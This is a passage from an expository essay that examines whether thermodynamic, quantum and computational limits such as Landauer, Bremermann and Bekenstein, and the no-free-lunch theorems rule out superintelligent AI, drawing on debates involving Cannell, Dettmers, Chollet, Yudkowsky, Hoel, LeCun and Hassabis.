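Cannell also puts 2021 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, within a factor of ten to a hundred of their limit. This is compatible with Tkachenko's 10^7 because the two use different limits. Cannell's is the least energy each switch and wire could use in the chip's existing circuits, while Tkachenko's is the least energy the multiplication needs, whatever circuit performs it.

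### The replies

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for an expert check of these claims in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The post drew more than a hundred comments. He gave four people $150 each, including the physicist Steven Byrnes, and collected their arguments in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

Byrnes rejects the tile model of a wire, in which each tile holds its own bit. In that model, copying a new value into a tile erases the old one, so Landauer's principle applies. But if a wire is a tenth of a millimeter long and its voltage takes 0.1 nanoseconds to rise, a signal crosses it in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. The parts of the wire never hold different values, so there is nothing to overwrite. Wires lose energy to electrical resistance instead, and the amount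 depends on the wire.

Another winner, who writes as spxtr, tested the claim on a commercial coaxial cable. If a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 meters of this cable, about 0.09 watts comes out and the rest turns into heat. Even the weakened signal could in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is around 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The example shows that no law of thermodynamics sets a minimum of 10 femtojoules, but it doesn't show that chip designers can do as well, because such a cable wouldn't fit on a chip.

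*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a third winner, DaemonicSigil, also disputes the other steps. A reliable bit does need an energy well above kT to hold it in place, but the computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The laws of physics also don't require a computer to multiply with noisy analog parts. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog one needs about 6,000. Moving information has no minimum energy, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any energy.

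Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, in which every erased bit loses all its energy and every wire has resistance. The brain and every AI chip are computers of this kind. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently, but said he didn't need a stronger claim because he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI on ordinary GPUs quickly makes itself vastly more efficient. That is a reasonable defense of his own conclusion, but his limit can't serve as a law against superintelligence, because it covers only the kinds of computer that people now build and such a law would have to cover every design.

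Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had given a talk on Cannell's view. By the end of the contest he thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued Cannell's writing on trade-offs in brain and computer design.

### Twenty watts and a megawatt

Even if Cannell is right about everything and no machine can ever use much less energy than a brain for the same computation, a data center can do more computation than a brain because it can draw far more than the brain's 20 watts from the power grid. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) attributes the brain's limit to pregnancy, because a woman has to feed two brains at once and her gut could not absorb enough food if they were any bigger. He therefore calls human intelligence a physical boundary, but that boundary comes from the food supply and does not apply to data centers.

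A machine with the brain's efficiency and a megawatt of power could do the work of 50,000 brains. If it were a thousand times less efficient, it could still do the work of 50. Commenters on the contest noted that a single rack in a data center draws about 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt would power about a hundred racks.

Extra power doesn't necessarily make a system more intelligent. Fifty thousand mediocre chemists may never match one brilliant one. But extra power can make a system faster. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than a human one would draw around 10 kilowatts and give off heat about as densely as a GPU. It could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. At a million times human speed, it would need 10 megawatts and, if it were the size of a brain, would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers would have to spread it out, so signals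 would take longer to cross it.

Energy does limit how many such systems the world could run. According to a comment under the prize announcement, if each human-level AI used 20 kilowatts, the world's total power production of less than 5 terawatts would support about 250 million of them. According to the same comment, the supply of GPUs would run out long before the power did. An energy limit of 250 million systems still leaves plenty of room for AI to surpass people.

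### Computing without erasing

Even Landauer's minimum applies only to computers that erase information. Most do, because ordinary logic gates discard some of their input. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three input pairs produce an output of 0, so that output isn't enough to determine what the input was.

A reversible gate's output contains enough information to recover its input. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, flips the third if the first two are both 1, and leaves those two unchanged. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again undoes the change. Engineers could in principle build any computation out of such gates, and no step would require a minimum amount of energy.

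A reversible computer can't erase its intermediate results as it goes, so they accumulate in memory. Erasing them at the end would release the heat that the computer had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the working memory to its blank state without erasing it. The calculation takes about twice as long, and the computer needs enough memory to record every step.

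Bennett later showed how to save memory by taking more time. If a calculation is divided into 1,024 equal stages, a computer that saves its state after every stage needs room for 1,024 saved states and does about twice the work. Alternatively, it can do the first half, use the result to do the second half, and then undo the first half to free the memory. It splits each half in the same way, down to single stages. Each doubling of the length triples the work, so the computer runs 3^10, or 59,049, stages in total. That is about 58 times the work of the original calculation, but the computer never stores more than 11 states at once.

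Reversible computers also have to run slowly, because friction and electrical resistance produce more heat the faster a process goes. The experiment that dragged a microscopic bead between two laser traps showed that faster erasure also produces more heat. In the simplest case, a gate that runs ten times slower loses a tenth as much energy per operation, but it then takes ten times as many gates to get the same output. Cannell doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature, and noted in 2023 that almost nobody was working on them. He may be right, but a law against AI would have to cover reversible computers too, and Landauer's principle does not.

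Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that reversible computing can make learning look free as well. An AI with a blank memory of n bits can copy n bits of information about its surroundings into it, using only reversible gates and as little heat as one likes. But blank memory is itself a resource, as it was for Maxwell's demon. If the AI has to reuse its memory, it can learn on average at most

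ΔI ≤ Q / (kT ln 2)

bits, where Q is the heat that it releases and ΔI is the mutual information it gains, the number of bits by which its memory reduces uncertainty about the environment.

This physical limit on learning is too loose to rule out superintelligence. At room temperature, it allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which an AI at the limit could fill using about 5 × 10^-8 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi call such limits conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware. They propose measuring systems by the bits they learn per joule, and separately by how much control they gain over their surroundings per joule, but neither measure sets a ceiling on how capable a system can become.

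### A network that does no arithmetic

Tkachenko's main result is about machines that avoid Landauer's minimum in another way. A digital bit has two long-lived states, and erasing it means forcing the system out of whichever state it is in. A system with only one resting state for each input has no such memory to erase.

He imagines a neural network in which springs take the place of arithmetic. An ordinary network calculates the values in each layer from those in the layer before, using a formula x_n = f_n(W_n x_(n−1) + b_n), where W_n and b_n are the parameters. In the physical version, springs of stiffness κ hold each layer near the value that the formula gives. The energy is

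H = (κ/2) Σ |x_n − f_n(W_n x_(n−1) + b_n)|²

This is zero when every layer has the right value, whatever the input is. If the input changes slowly, the network slides from one correct answer to the next, like a ball rolling along the floor of a level valley. Tkachenko proves that this takes no net work at any temperature. Producing an answer (inference) therefore has no minimum energy if there is no limit on how long it takes.

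A network running at a finite speed must do work against drag. The minimum work is proportional to the square of the distance its parts must move, divided by the time available. At the fastest speed that still gives reliable answers, this is about kT for each value in the widest layer. For a network a million values wide, that is roughly 10^-14 joules per token, compared with about one joule today.

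In Tkachenko's model, learning, by contrast, takes at least a few kT per parameter, no matter how slowly the training goes. Heat makes the parameters jitter, so training has to hold each one firmly enough that its value can be distinguished from the noise. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the total is about 10^-8 joules, whereas by his figures training a real model of that size used around 10^12 joules.

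Nobody has built such a network. Tkachenko simulated one with 30 artificial neurons that recognized handwritten digits, and the work it required came within 4 percent of the theoretical minimum. His proof leaves out attention, the mechanism by which language models relate one token to another, and it doesn't count the energy needed to hold the parameters in place after training. In real devices, converting and controlling signals would use far more energy than the minimum. Some of the potential savings may still be achievable. Tkachenko cites a probabilistic chip design whose developers project that it would match a GPU on one image task using about a ten-thousandth of the energy.

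### Dettmers and the limits of engineering

A stronger case for an energy limit on AI comes from the chips companies can actually make. Dettmers argues that AI is running out of hardware improvements. A processor has to fetch its data from memory, and the larger the memory, the farther the data has to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but improve data movement much less, so if a chip had more arithmetic units, many would sit idle waiting for data. He says that GPUs stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones helped a lot, but few bits are left to cut.

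Dettmers combines this with a claim about research in general, that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years, better GPUs supplied much of that growth. Without further improvements in GPUs, companies have to buy more chips to sustain it, and in December 2025 he expected this to last "maybe one, maybe two more years". He expects improvements in how companies connect chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

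Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. Large training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and systems that answer users often use less than 10 percent. Perfect software could therefore make training up to five times faster on the same chips. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest ones had yet to appear.

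Fu's figures show room for improvement, but some of it may be out of reach. A chip that is waiting for data counts as underused, so low utilization is partly caused by the problem Dettmers describes. The two debated this on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (January 2026), where Dettmers again blamed the movement of data between memory and processor. They agreed that AI agents had become very useful. That month Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text, and said that AI had written over 95 percent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

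AI models kept improving quickly in 2026, which counts against his essay's suggestion that Google's then-latest Gemini model might mark the end of meaningful progress. It doesn't refute his forecast about scaling, which allowed for growth until the end of 2027. It also doesn't settle whether GPUs have stalled, because a company can also get a better model by buying more chips or training it better.

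Even if the forecast proves correct, it will describe a limit on engineering. According to DaemonicSigil, an argument from thermodynamics should consist of claims about energy, entropy and the reversibility of physical laws, and should not depend on when somebody invents a better superconductor. Dettmers's argument depends on how manufacturers stack memory, how small a number a network can use, and whether anyone finds a better design than today's. It is more like identifying the flaw in the overbalanced wheel than like invoking the conservation of energy. His rule about exponential resources is more general, but it doesn't forbid progress. If each improvement takes ten times the resources of the last, the third from now will take a thousand times as much as the latest one, and whether anyone will pay for it is a question of economics.

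His definitions also make the conclusion sound stronger. He counts a system as artificial general intelligence only if it can also do physical work, so part of his case is that robots are too expensive to train. He calls superintelligence a fantasy because he takes it to require unlimited self-improvement. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without limit, but an AI could still become far better at chemistry than any human through a finite number of improvements, each harder than the one before.

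## The maximum speed and memory of any computer

A reversible computer can avoid Landauer's minimum, but it still needs energy to run fast. It may recover all of that energy afterward, but the amount it has while running limits its speed. This limit applies whether or not the computer erases anything. Since a kilogram of matter contains a fixed amount of energy, a kilogram of computer has a maximum speed.

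### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann arrived at such a limit while thinking about evolution. *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (Bremermann, 1962) treats evolution as a search for the best combination of genes. If an organism has 10,000 genes and each comes in two versions, there are 2^10,000 combinations, or about 10^3000. Bremermann wanted to show that neither nature nor any future computer could find the best one by trying them all, so he needed a maximum speed that held for every design, living or artificial. He derived it in four steps.

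1. A computer of mass m has at most mc² of energy with which to represent information.
2. Suppose each part of the computer represents one bit by having either energy ΔE or none. The computer can then have at most mc²/ΔE such parts.
3. Something has to read the bits. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, ΔE Δt ≥ h, to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot distinguish energies closer together than h/Δt. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.
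4. The computer can therefore process at most mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt, or mc²/h bits per second.

The maximum processing speed for a one-kilogram computer is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, a figure now known as Bremermann's limit. Bremermann rounded it up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram and counted the power supply as part of the computer's mass.

The third step is wrong, because the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that a short measurement can determine energy precisely. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein later objected to how Bremermann had linked quantum uncertainty to noise in a communication channel. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, call that link dubious at the very least. Bremermann had presented the result as a conjecture. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, say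 that later work vindicated him to some extent, because other arguments also lead to a limit proportional to energy.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

One of those arguments starts from the limit on how fast a quantum system can change. When a bit flips, the computer moves to a new state that a measurement can distinguish from the old one with certainty. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least πħ/2E to make such a change, where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π.

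The proof is short. A quantum state combines several energy levels. Level n has energy Eₙ and weight pₙ, and the weights add to 1. To be fully distinguishable from the starting state, the state at time t must satisfy

Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) = 0 and Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) = 0

For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the levels makes the cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves

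0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t ≥ πħ/2E

A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second if each operation takes it to a fully distinguishable state. For one kilogram that is 5.4 × 10^50, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs more slowly.

However, *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a loophole, a quantum computer that can perform any number of steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. At any moment, the computer is in a combination of many stages of the calculation. This combination moves forward like a wave, so each state overlaps almost completely with the one before it. The more steps the calculation has, the faster the computer can run for its energy, without limit. But each step requires an extra quantum bit, so the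 computer grows too. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit must also account for how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

### Bekenstein's bound on memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory. Bekenstein found one by thinking about black holes. If a small, light object could contain unlimited entropy, someone could drop it into a black hole and destroy more entropy than the hole gained, in violation of the second law. To prevent this, the number of bits I in a sphere of radius R containing energy E must satisfy

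I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Physicists have since supported this bound with quantum arguments that don't involve gravity. Under the bound, a kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere can store at most about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gives a much lower maximum for a kilogram, 10^17 bits. But this is roughly the figure for a kilogram compressed into a black hole, and a larger computer of the same mass can store more.

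### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-liter laptop. The laptop would have to convert all its mass into usable energy to reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd assumed that this energy takes the form of light filling the liter, and estimated the laptop's memory from the light's entropy at about 2 × 10^31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. The temperature would be about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

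Keeping such a computer working would be even harder than building it. It would have to radiate its errors away through its surface, so it would have to make fewer than one error per 10 billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Xue and Ratner (2005), in *Molecular Electronics*, call it inconceivable that present-day technology could control a computer at that temperature.

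Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second, limited by the strength of the forces between nuclei and electrons. Some quantum logic gates already flip a bit as fast as the theorem allows for the energy they use. Ordinary computers are much slower because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

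### Comparison with the brain

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain is uncertain. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

| | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| One human brain | 10^15 |
| Eight billion human brains | 8 × 10^24 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, Lloyd's estimate | 10^40 |
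| One kilogram, Bremermann's limit | 1.36 × 10^50 |
| One kilogram, Margolus-Levitin limit | 5.4 × 10^50 |

The ultimate laptop would be about 5 × 10^35 times as fast as a brain. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the brain estimates count additions and multiplications while Lloyd counts operations on single bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a thousand or so bit operations, which reduces the ratio to about 10^32. If the brain needs 10^21 operations per second, the ratio is still more than 10^26. Even the kilogram of ordinary matter could do about a trillion times as much arithmetic as all living people's brains combined.

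Some calculations can't be divided among many processors, so the speed of a single chain of steps also matters. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that if a one-kilogram computer ran at Bremermann's limit one step at a time, it would have to be smaller than 2 × 10^-42 meters for a signal to cross it in each step. It would become a black hole long before it was that small. The paper puts the maximum for a computer working one step at a time at about 10^43 steps per second, whatever its mass. The computer scientist Woody Bledsoe calculated that a computer made of matter no denser than anything on Earth would need at least 10^-20 seconds to fetch data from memory. That allows up to 10^20 fetches per second, whereas a neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second.

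These laws would exclude superintelligence only if thinking much better than the best humans took at least 10^26 times as much computation as a brain performs. Differences among people give no reason to expect this, since a brilliant chemist's brain uses about as much power as anyone else's. The laws therefore do not meet the fourth exclusion condition, which requires the threshold to lie below the claimed capability. The futurist Anders Sandberg used such limits to work out how planet-sized computers might operate.

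### What these limits exclude

The limits do rule out solving some problems by brute force, or trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the Margolus-Levitin limit for ten billion years, could perform about 10^93 operations. Bremermann's figures give nearly the same number. A problem is called transcomputational if solving it requires processing more than 10^93 bits (Lipton, 2015, *Transcomputational Problems*).

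Bremermann used an estimate from Marvin Minsky that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. At one operation per sequence, the Earth-sized computer could try only one in every 10^27.

A 300-bit key has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible values. By Bremermann's limit, an Earth-sized computer could just search them all, with roughly 500 operations per key, although Bremermann himself considered a search of this size impossible. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, and at 309 bits they outnumber the computer's 10^93 operations. According to Lipton, adding less than 30 to that exponent takes the number beyond the scale of the known universe, so even a computer that large could handle only about 100 more bits. A quantum computer can search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, which doubles the length of key it could break, but longer keys would still be beyond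 its reach.

The limits also rule out one form of unlimited intelligence, an AI that keeps increasing its speed and memory forever within a fixed region. Adding mass to a computer makes it faster, but a one-liter sphere can hold only about seven times the mass of the Earth before it becomes a black hole. At that point it could perform at most about 2 × 10^76 operations per second on 7 × 10^67 bits. Computers are still very far from this limit. In 2000 Lloyd estimated that they would need another 250 years of Moore's law, with their power doubling every two years, just to match his one-kilogram laptop. He thought it highly unlikely that this growth would last so long.

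### Why intelligence needs shortcuts

Bremermann concluded that faster computers would not be enough to solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. Researchers would have to look "for quality, for refinements, for tricks". Making a computer a trillion times faster adds at most 40 bits to the length of the keys it can search exhaustively in a given time. He therefore wrote that for questions of principle, the computers of 1962 were about as fast as computers would ever be.

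Evolution had to use shortcuts too. The simplest is to change one gene at a time and keep the changes that help, but this can get stuck. Suppose an organism has a fitness of 1/2, changing either of two genes alone reduces its fitness to 0, and changing both raises it to 1. Then no single change helps. Bremermann suspected that sexual reproduction helps species get past this problem by combining genes from different individuals. He and a programmer, S. Salaff, tested the idea on mathematical problems by "mating" partial solutions. On one type of problem it worked with four variables or fewer, but with eight the whole population tended to get stuck.

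The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, applied Bremermann's limit to the study of complex systems. He rounded the maximum up to 10^100 and argued that systems theorists should become experts in simplification, because they have no more than these resources and face vastly larger problems. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) gives the example of a system of 194 parts, each with three possible settings. Testing every combination would take about as many trials as an Earth-sized computer could perform, so engineers test typical and critical cases.

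A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville imagined a class of 30 pupils, each with a billion possible brain states, and argued that no teacher could strictly control a class with the resulting 10^270 combinations. Fischer agrees that teachers shouldn't try to exert such control, but on ethical grounds, and rejects the claim that learning or teaching requires computation on this scale. People can ignore huge numbers of options, as chess players do when they consider only a few moves. Listing all the combinations in Glanville's example is impossible, but recording the class's current combination takes only about 900 bits.

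Chess programs now beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the 10^120 possible sequences of moves. They don't play perfectly, but they only have to choose better moves than their opponents. Many other problems too large for brute force also have useful approximate solutions, and a superintelligence could use those, as people do.

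## The no-free-lunch theorems and the case against general intelligence

Shortcuts only help with problems that suit them. A chess player can ignore most moves because good moves have features in common. If a game assigned wins and losses at random, this would work no better than picking a move blindly. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this idea by proving that no method of learning or searching does better than any other when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Some researchers have concluded that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be general. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and argues that superintelligence is impossible.

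### Proof by counting

The physicist David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. A learning algorithm takes some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of new inputs. Wolpert showed that all learning algorithms have the same error rate on the new inputs when averaged equally over every possible way of labeling the inputs.

Four inputs and two labels are enough to show why. Suppose a castaway finds four kinds of berry, each either safe (0) or poisonous (1). That makes 2^4 = 16 possibilities. The castaway eats A and B, and both turn out to be safe, which leaves four:

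| Possibility | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The castaway has the same evidence in all four cases, so any rule for predicting from that evidence, however clever, gives the same answer in all four. C is safe in two of the cases and poisonous in the other two, so the rule is right in two cases whichever answer it gives.

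The same count works for any number of inputs and labels. With n inputs, k labels and m inputs seen, k^(n−m) functions remain possible, and each label for a given unseen input appears in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible labels for input 0, about 15 quintillion each, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

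In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search. Their searcher tries one option at a time, never repeats one, and learns nothing about an option except its score. For any two search algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, and any way c of grading the results,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over every possible function f from options to scores. Y is the list of scores that the algorithm finds in m tries, and δ is 1 if the grade for that list equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which its algorithm gets grade k, and the two counts are always equal. An algorithm that moves toward higher scores finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than an algorithm that moves away from them. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, also report that if n of N options are good,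 every algorithm needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average to find one, which is 100 tries when 9 of 999 options are good.

An earlier version, Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), most resembles the energy laws. It proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with equally bad performance in others. Schaffer measured performance as accuracy on unseen examples minus the 50 percent that guessing would achieve. If the castaway predicts that C and D are both safe, the score is +50 points in the first case, 0 in the second and third, and −50 in the fourth. The total is zero, as it is for any other prediction. If this law worked like the conservation of energy, an AI that learned well at everything would be as suspect as a machine that creates energy.

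### What the average assumes

Energy conservation applies to each machine separately, whereas Schaffer's total sums a learner's performance over every possible world. A learner operates only in the actual world. If it does well there, it must do badly in some other possible worlds, but those need not exist.

Counting every world equally is an assumption. Giving all 16 berry possibilities the same weight means assuming that a separate coin toss decided whether each kind is poisonous, so tasting A reveals nothing about C. Suppose the castaway instead puts half the weight on the two possibilities in which all four berries are alike, and spreads the other half evenly over all 16. Each of those two then has a weight of 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, and every other possibility has 1/32. After two safe berries, the four remaining possibilities have a total weight of 12/32. C is safe in two of them, the one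 in which all four berries are safe, with a weight of 9/32, and one other, with a weight of 1/32. The probability that C is safe is therefore 10/12, or 5/6.

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, raised this objection a year after Schaffer's paper. They accepted his law, but pointed out that it adds up performance across situations without regard to how probable each one is, so it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. In such a universe, a million-pixel black-and-white photograph would almost always show static. Rao and colleagues proposed weighting each situation by its probability. The total then stays fixed only if the universe has certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to assume it does.

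For search, Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley worked out the required symmetry in 2001. If all the functions in a class of problems are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on the class if, and only if, shuffling which options get which scores in any of its functions always gives a function that is also in the class. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, no order of opening them is better than another, but if the prize is never behind the fourth door, a searcher who leaves that door until last does better than one who opens it earlier.

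Few classes have this symmetry. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derived a formula for how many do. The 16 functions on four inputs and two labels can form 65,535 different classes, of which only 31 have the symmetry. With eight inputs, the share falls to about 4 × 10^-75. The rarity of symmetric classes doesn't show that they are unimportant, because the problems found in nature don't come from classes drawn at random.

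Igel and Toussaint therefore add a second argument. Real problems usually define which options are close to each other and limit how sharply neighboring options can differ. For instance, neighboring towns have similar temperatures. Shuffling a weather map would put arctic cold next to tropical heat, so realistic weather maps do not form a symmetric class. A limit on the number of separate low points on the map also breaks the symmetry.

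*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that such results led many researchers to conclude that the theorems matter little for practical search. Others still study the exceptions. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) examines problems small enough to list completely, involving the 24 orderings of four items, and finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others. But a broken symmetry guarantees only that some algorithm has an advantage, not which one, and the advantage may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint call this a "Free Appetizer".

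### How general can a predictor be?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" to argue that AI systems could not enter a runaway process of designing better successors. He wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that the theorem establishes this as a fact. He argued that an octopus is specialized in being an octopus and a human in being human.

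Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He quotes Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then works through the problem of predicting coin flips when the coin may be biased. A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century puts the probability of heads, after M heads and N tails, at

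(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Its estimate of the probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and settles close to the coin's true frequency, whatever that is. But the rule can't capture patterns in the order of flips. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the estimate settles close to 1/3 for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly.

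The table shows the long-run average loss per flip, in bits, for four predictors on four kinds of sequence. A lower loss is better. The loss on each flip is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual result.

| Predictor | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads | Repeating pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% heads | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 73% heads | 1.17 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
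| Laplace's rule | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Laplace's rule with pattern recognition | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

If every sequence of flips were equally likely, only the fair-coin column would matter, and no predictor in that column can do better than predicting 50 percent, even after a thousand heads in a row. In the other columns, the more flexible predictors do at least as well as the rigid ones and often much better. Yudkowsky concludes that some predictors can be more general than others across the kinds of environment the real world is likely to contain, even if none is better over all possible environments.

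This flexibility also carries only a small penalty. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the total loss under Laplace's rule averages about 4 bits more than under a predictor that always gives heads a 50 percent chance. Over 1,000 flips of the coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, it averages about 154 bits less.

Chollet is right that a system's intelligence depends on the problems it faces. Yudkowsky agrees that human intelligence suits a particular class of problems, but he thinks that class is very broad. People evolved on Earth but can work on the Moon, because they can use past experience to predict what will happen there too. If the charge of an electron changed unpredictably from one moment to the next, people could learn nothing from experience, but no AI has to work in such a universe.

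### Specialists and generalists

Hoel's essay "Superintelligence Is a Free Lunch", first published in 2017 and later updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", under which adapting an organism, a brain or a neural network to some tasks makes it worse at others. Hoel doesn't rely on the theorems directly because, as he acknowledges, they cover all possible problems without weighing how likely they are.

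Hoel asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than anything living there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such a creature, even though it can be defined. In the same way, Hoel argues, no single brain or network can play perfect Go and also factor enormous numbers, bluff at poker and plan world domination. As evidence, he cites research in which no single program did well across a range of computer games, and the difficulty of getting a neural network trained on one task to do well on another.

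The analogy has some force, because a superintelligence would have to beat the best chemists at chemistry and the best lawyers at law, much as the superorganism would have to beat every species in its own niche. But many of the trade-offs in animals arise because an animal has only one body, which can't be both an orca's and a bacterium's. A computer can store both a Go program and a factoring program and run whichever it needs. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a LessWrong post, points out that Hoel's kind of argument works only if some resource, such as memory or training time, is also limited. With more of that resource, someone could combine all the specialists into one system.

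A reader who replied to Hoel's essay also observed that a system has to give up one ability to gain another only if it is already as good as its resources allow. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and other systems may be able to do much better than humans too.

In a note later added to the essay, Hoel grants that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime. He still thinks superintelligence is impossible. His principle would therefore have to allow machines to match people at all kinds of tasks but prevent them from going much further, and the essay doesn't explain why trade-offs would become prohibitive at that point.

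### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" at it because human memory is too small to explore many sequences of moves.

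Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that under the no-free-lunch theorem any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, he wrote, such a system could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

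In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if a brain could in principle run any program, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards.

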